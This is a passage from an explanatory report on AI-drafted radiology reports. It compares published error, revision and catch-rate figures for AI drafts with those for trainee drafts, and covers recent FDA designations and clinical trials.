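With the AI's help, radiologists took 10.8 seconds to read X-rays on which it had found nothing. Reading times hardly changed for X-rays on which it had found something (18.4 and 18.6 seconds). The software didn't write drafts, but radiologists seem to have spent slightly less time looking when it had found nothing. If they treat drafts the same way, they will spend the least time on the reports most likely to have a serious omission.

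Radiologists at Northwestern saved much less time, going from 189 to 160 seconds per X-ray. The average radiologist there could have saved those 29 seconds by typing less, without spending any less time on the images.

### Products awaiting US approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared modern AI systems that detect abnormalities. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes one that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Another, by a2z, is meant to flag seven urgent findings on CT, not to draft reports, according to AuntMinnie's *a2z Radiology AI nabs U.S. FDA clearance for CT device*.

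In 2026, several drafting products received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up the agency's review but doesn't authorize sale. Cognita, the AI lab of the company Mosaic, received it in March for a chest X-ray model. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that its First Read product had received the designation, and acknowledged that automation bias (relying too heavily on a machine's advice) is a known risk of such products. Harrison.ai followed in November. In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company stresses that the FDA has not cleared or approved the product and notes that only 16% of devices with the designation have ever received marketing authorization.

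The companies have published some results for these newer models, mostly about the drafts. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* compares AI drafts with radiologists' original reports on 237,905 X-rays and CT scans. Panels of radiologists reviewed a sample of the findings without knowing which source each came from. The company reports that clinically significant errors were no more common in the drafts than in the original reports, and that the models increased detection of 50 conditions by an average of about 40%.

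If the 40% means 40 extra findings for every 100 in the original reports, the radiologists had reported at most 71% of the confirmed findings. They may have missed many findings, or left out ones that didn't seem worth mentioning. The 40% also counts only the findings the models added, not those they omitted. Radiologists in a large US practice are using the models under a research protocol, so it should be possible to measure how often they catch the omissions.

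Harrison.ai announced that, across 14 types of important finding, its drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Both the draft and the radiologist missed the other 37%. If they missed the same number of findings overall, these shared misses would also be 37% of the draft's misses, and the radiologist working alone would have found the other 63%. That is close to the 67% catch rate in the UK audit. But the assumption of equal miss rates may be wrong, and radiologists who had seen the draft might have found fewer.

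*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of First Read on more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray images, in which radiologists using it made significantly fewer major errors. This is encouraging, but better drafts could reduce errors in the final reports without any improvement in checking.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. Its discussion paper, summarized in FDA (2026), proposes a competency assessment loosely based on how physicians are trained and evaluated. A device would go through benchmark tests, then confirmation in clinical use, then monitoring after release. For a drafting product, the clinical stage could include measuring the catch rate, since a benchmark of the model alone can't provide it.

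### AI and trainee drafts side by side

The table compares the available figures with those for trainees' drafts. The letters mark the AI figures that can't be compared directly with a trainee figure in the same column, and give the reason:

- **X**: The AI figure is for X-rays, but the trainee figure is for CT.
- **R**: The radiologists were readers in a study, not doing their ordinary work.
- **P**: Researchers planted the errors.
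- **M**: The study measured something different.

A dash means that there is no published figure to compare.

| | Drafts with an error | Drafts changed in review | Errors caught | Errors in signed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provisional reports, including trainees'** | | | | |
| UK audit, abdominal CT | 7.6% (major) | 6.4% (major) | 67% | 2.9% (major) |
| Large US series, X-rays | – | 0.7% to 1.4% (logged as major) | – | – |
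| **AI drafts** | | | | |
| Huang and colleagues, X-rays, 2023 model | – | 31% of words for chest, 63% for other X-rays (M) | – | 0.14% had an addendum (X, M) |
| Large study in the systematic review, chest X-rays | Finding missing in 18.5% of ratings (X, R, M) | 29.5% not accepted (R, M) | – | – |
| Radiology Business, chest X-rays, KARA-CXR | – | 45.4% at the start, 39.8% at the end (R, M) | – | – |
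| Health Imaging, chest X-rays, AIRead in 2023 | – | – | – | 9.2% of mediastinal and 12.6% of pleural abnormalities missed (X, R, M) |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues, abdominal CT, 2025 model | – | – | – | 14% of acute findings in the consensus missed (R, M) |
| Acosta and colleagues, chest CT, GPT-4 | 50% (P, R) | – | At least 47%, if all planted errors were significant (P, R) | 0.27 errors per report (P, R, M) |

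Every AI figure has at least one letter, so none can be compared directly with the trainee figure. The catch-rate column has the fewest entries. Its only AI entry is a lower limit for simulated drafts, calculated from a pilot with three readers.

No study seems to have had the same radiologists review both residents' drafts and AI drafts, which would be the most useful comparison. The closest is a trial at three Chinese hospitals, *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without drafts by Janus-Pro-CXR, a one-billion-parameter model built on an open model from DeepSeek. For each of 296 patients, each group produced one chest X-ray report. Senior radiologists then reviewed and revised the reports before release.

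In the study by Bai and colleagues, senior radiologists saw reports written with and without AI drafts, but a resident had already edited every AI draft that reached them. Evaluators gave the AI-assisted reports slightly higher agreement scores (4.30 compared with 4.14 out of 5). Bai and colleagues did not measure how many errors the senior radiologists caught in either group. They plan to study what happens when AI drafts go straight to a senior radiologist.

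In Bai and colleagues' trial, residents diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of cases with AI drafts and 36.1% without them. The researchers suggest that the drafts gave residents the confidence to turn a possible diagnosis into a definite one. Some of the additional diagnoses may have been correct, but the trial had no independent standard to check them against. If any were wrong, the senior radiologist received a model's error that a resident appeared to agree with, without the hedge that might have prompted a second look.

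Northwestern's radiologists edit both trainees' drafts and a model's, so it is well placed to run the missing comparison of how often the same radiologists catch errors in each. Huang and colleagues excluded X-rays with trainee involvement to measure the model's effect on its own. A follow-up could include those X-rays and add an independent reading of every X-ray to identify the errors in both kinds of draft.
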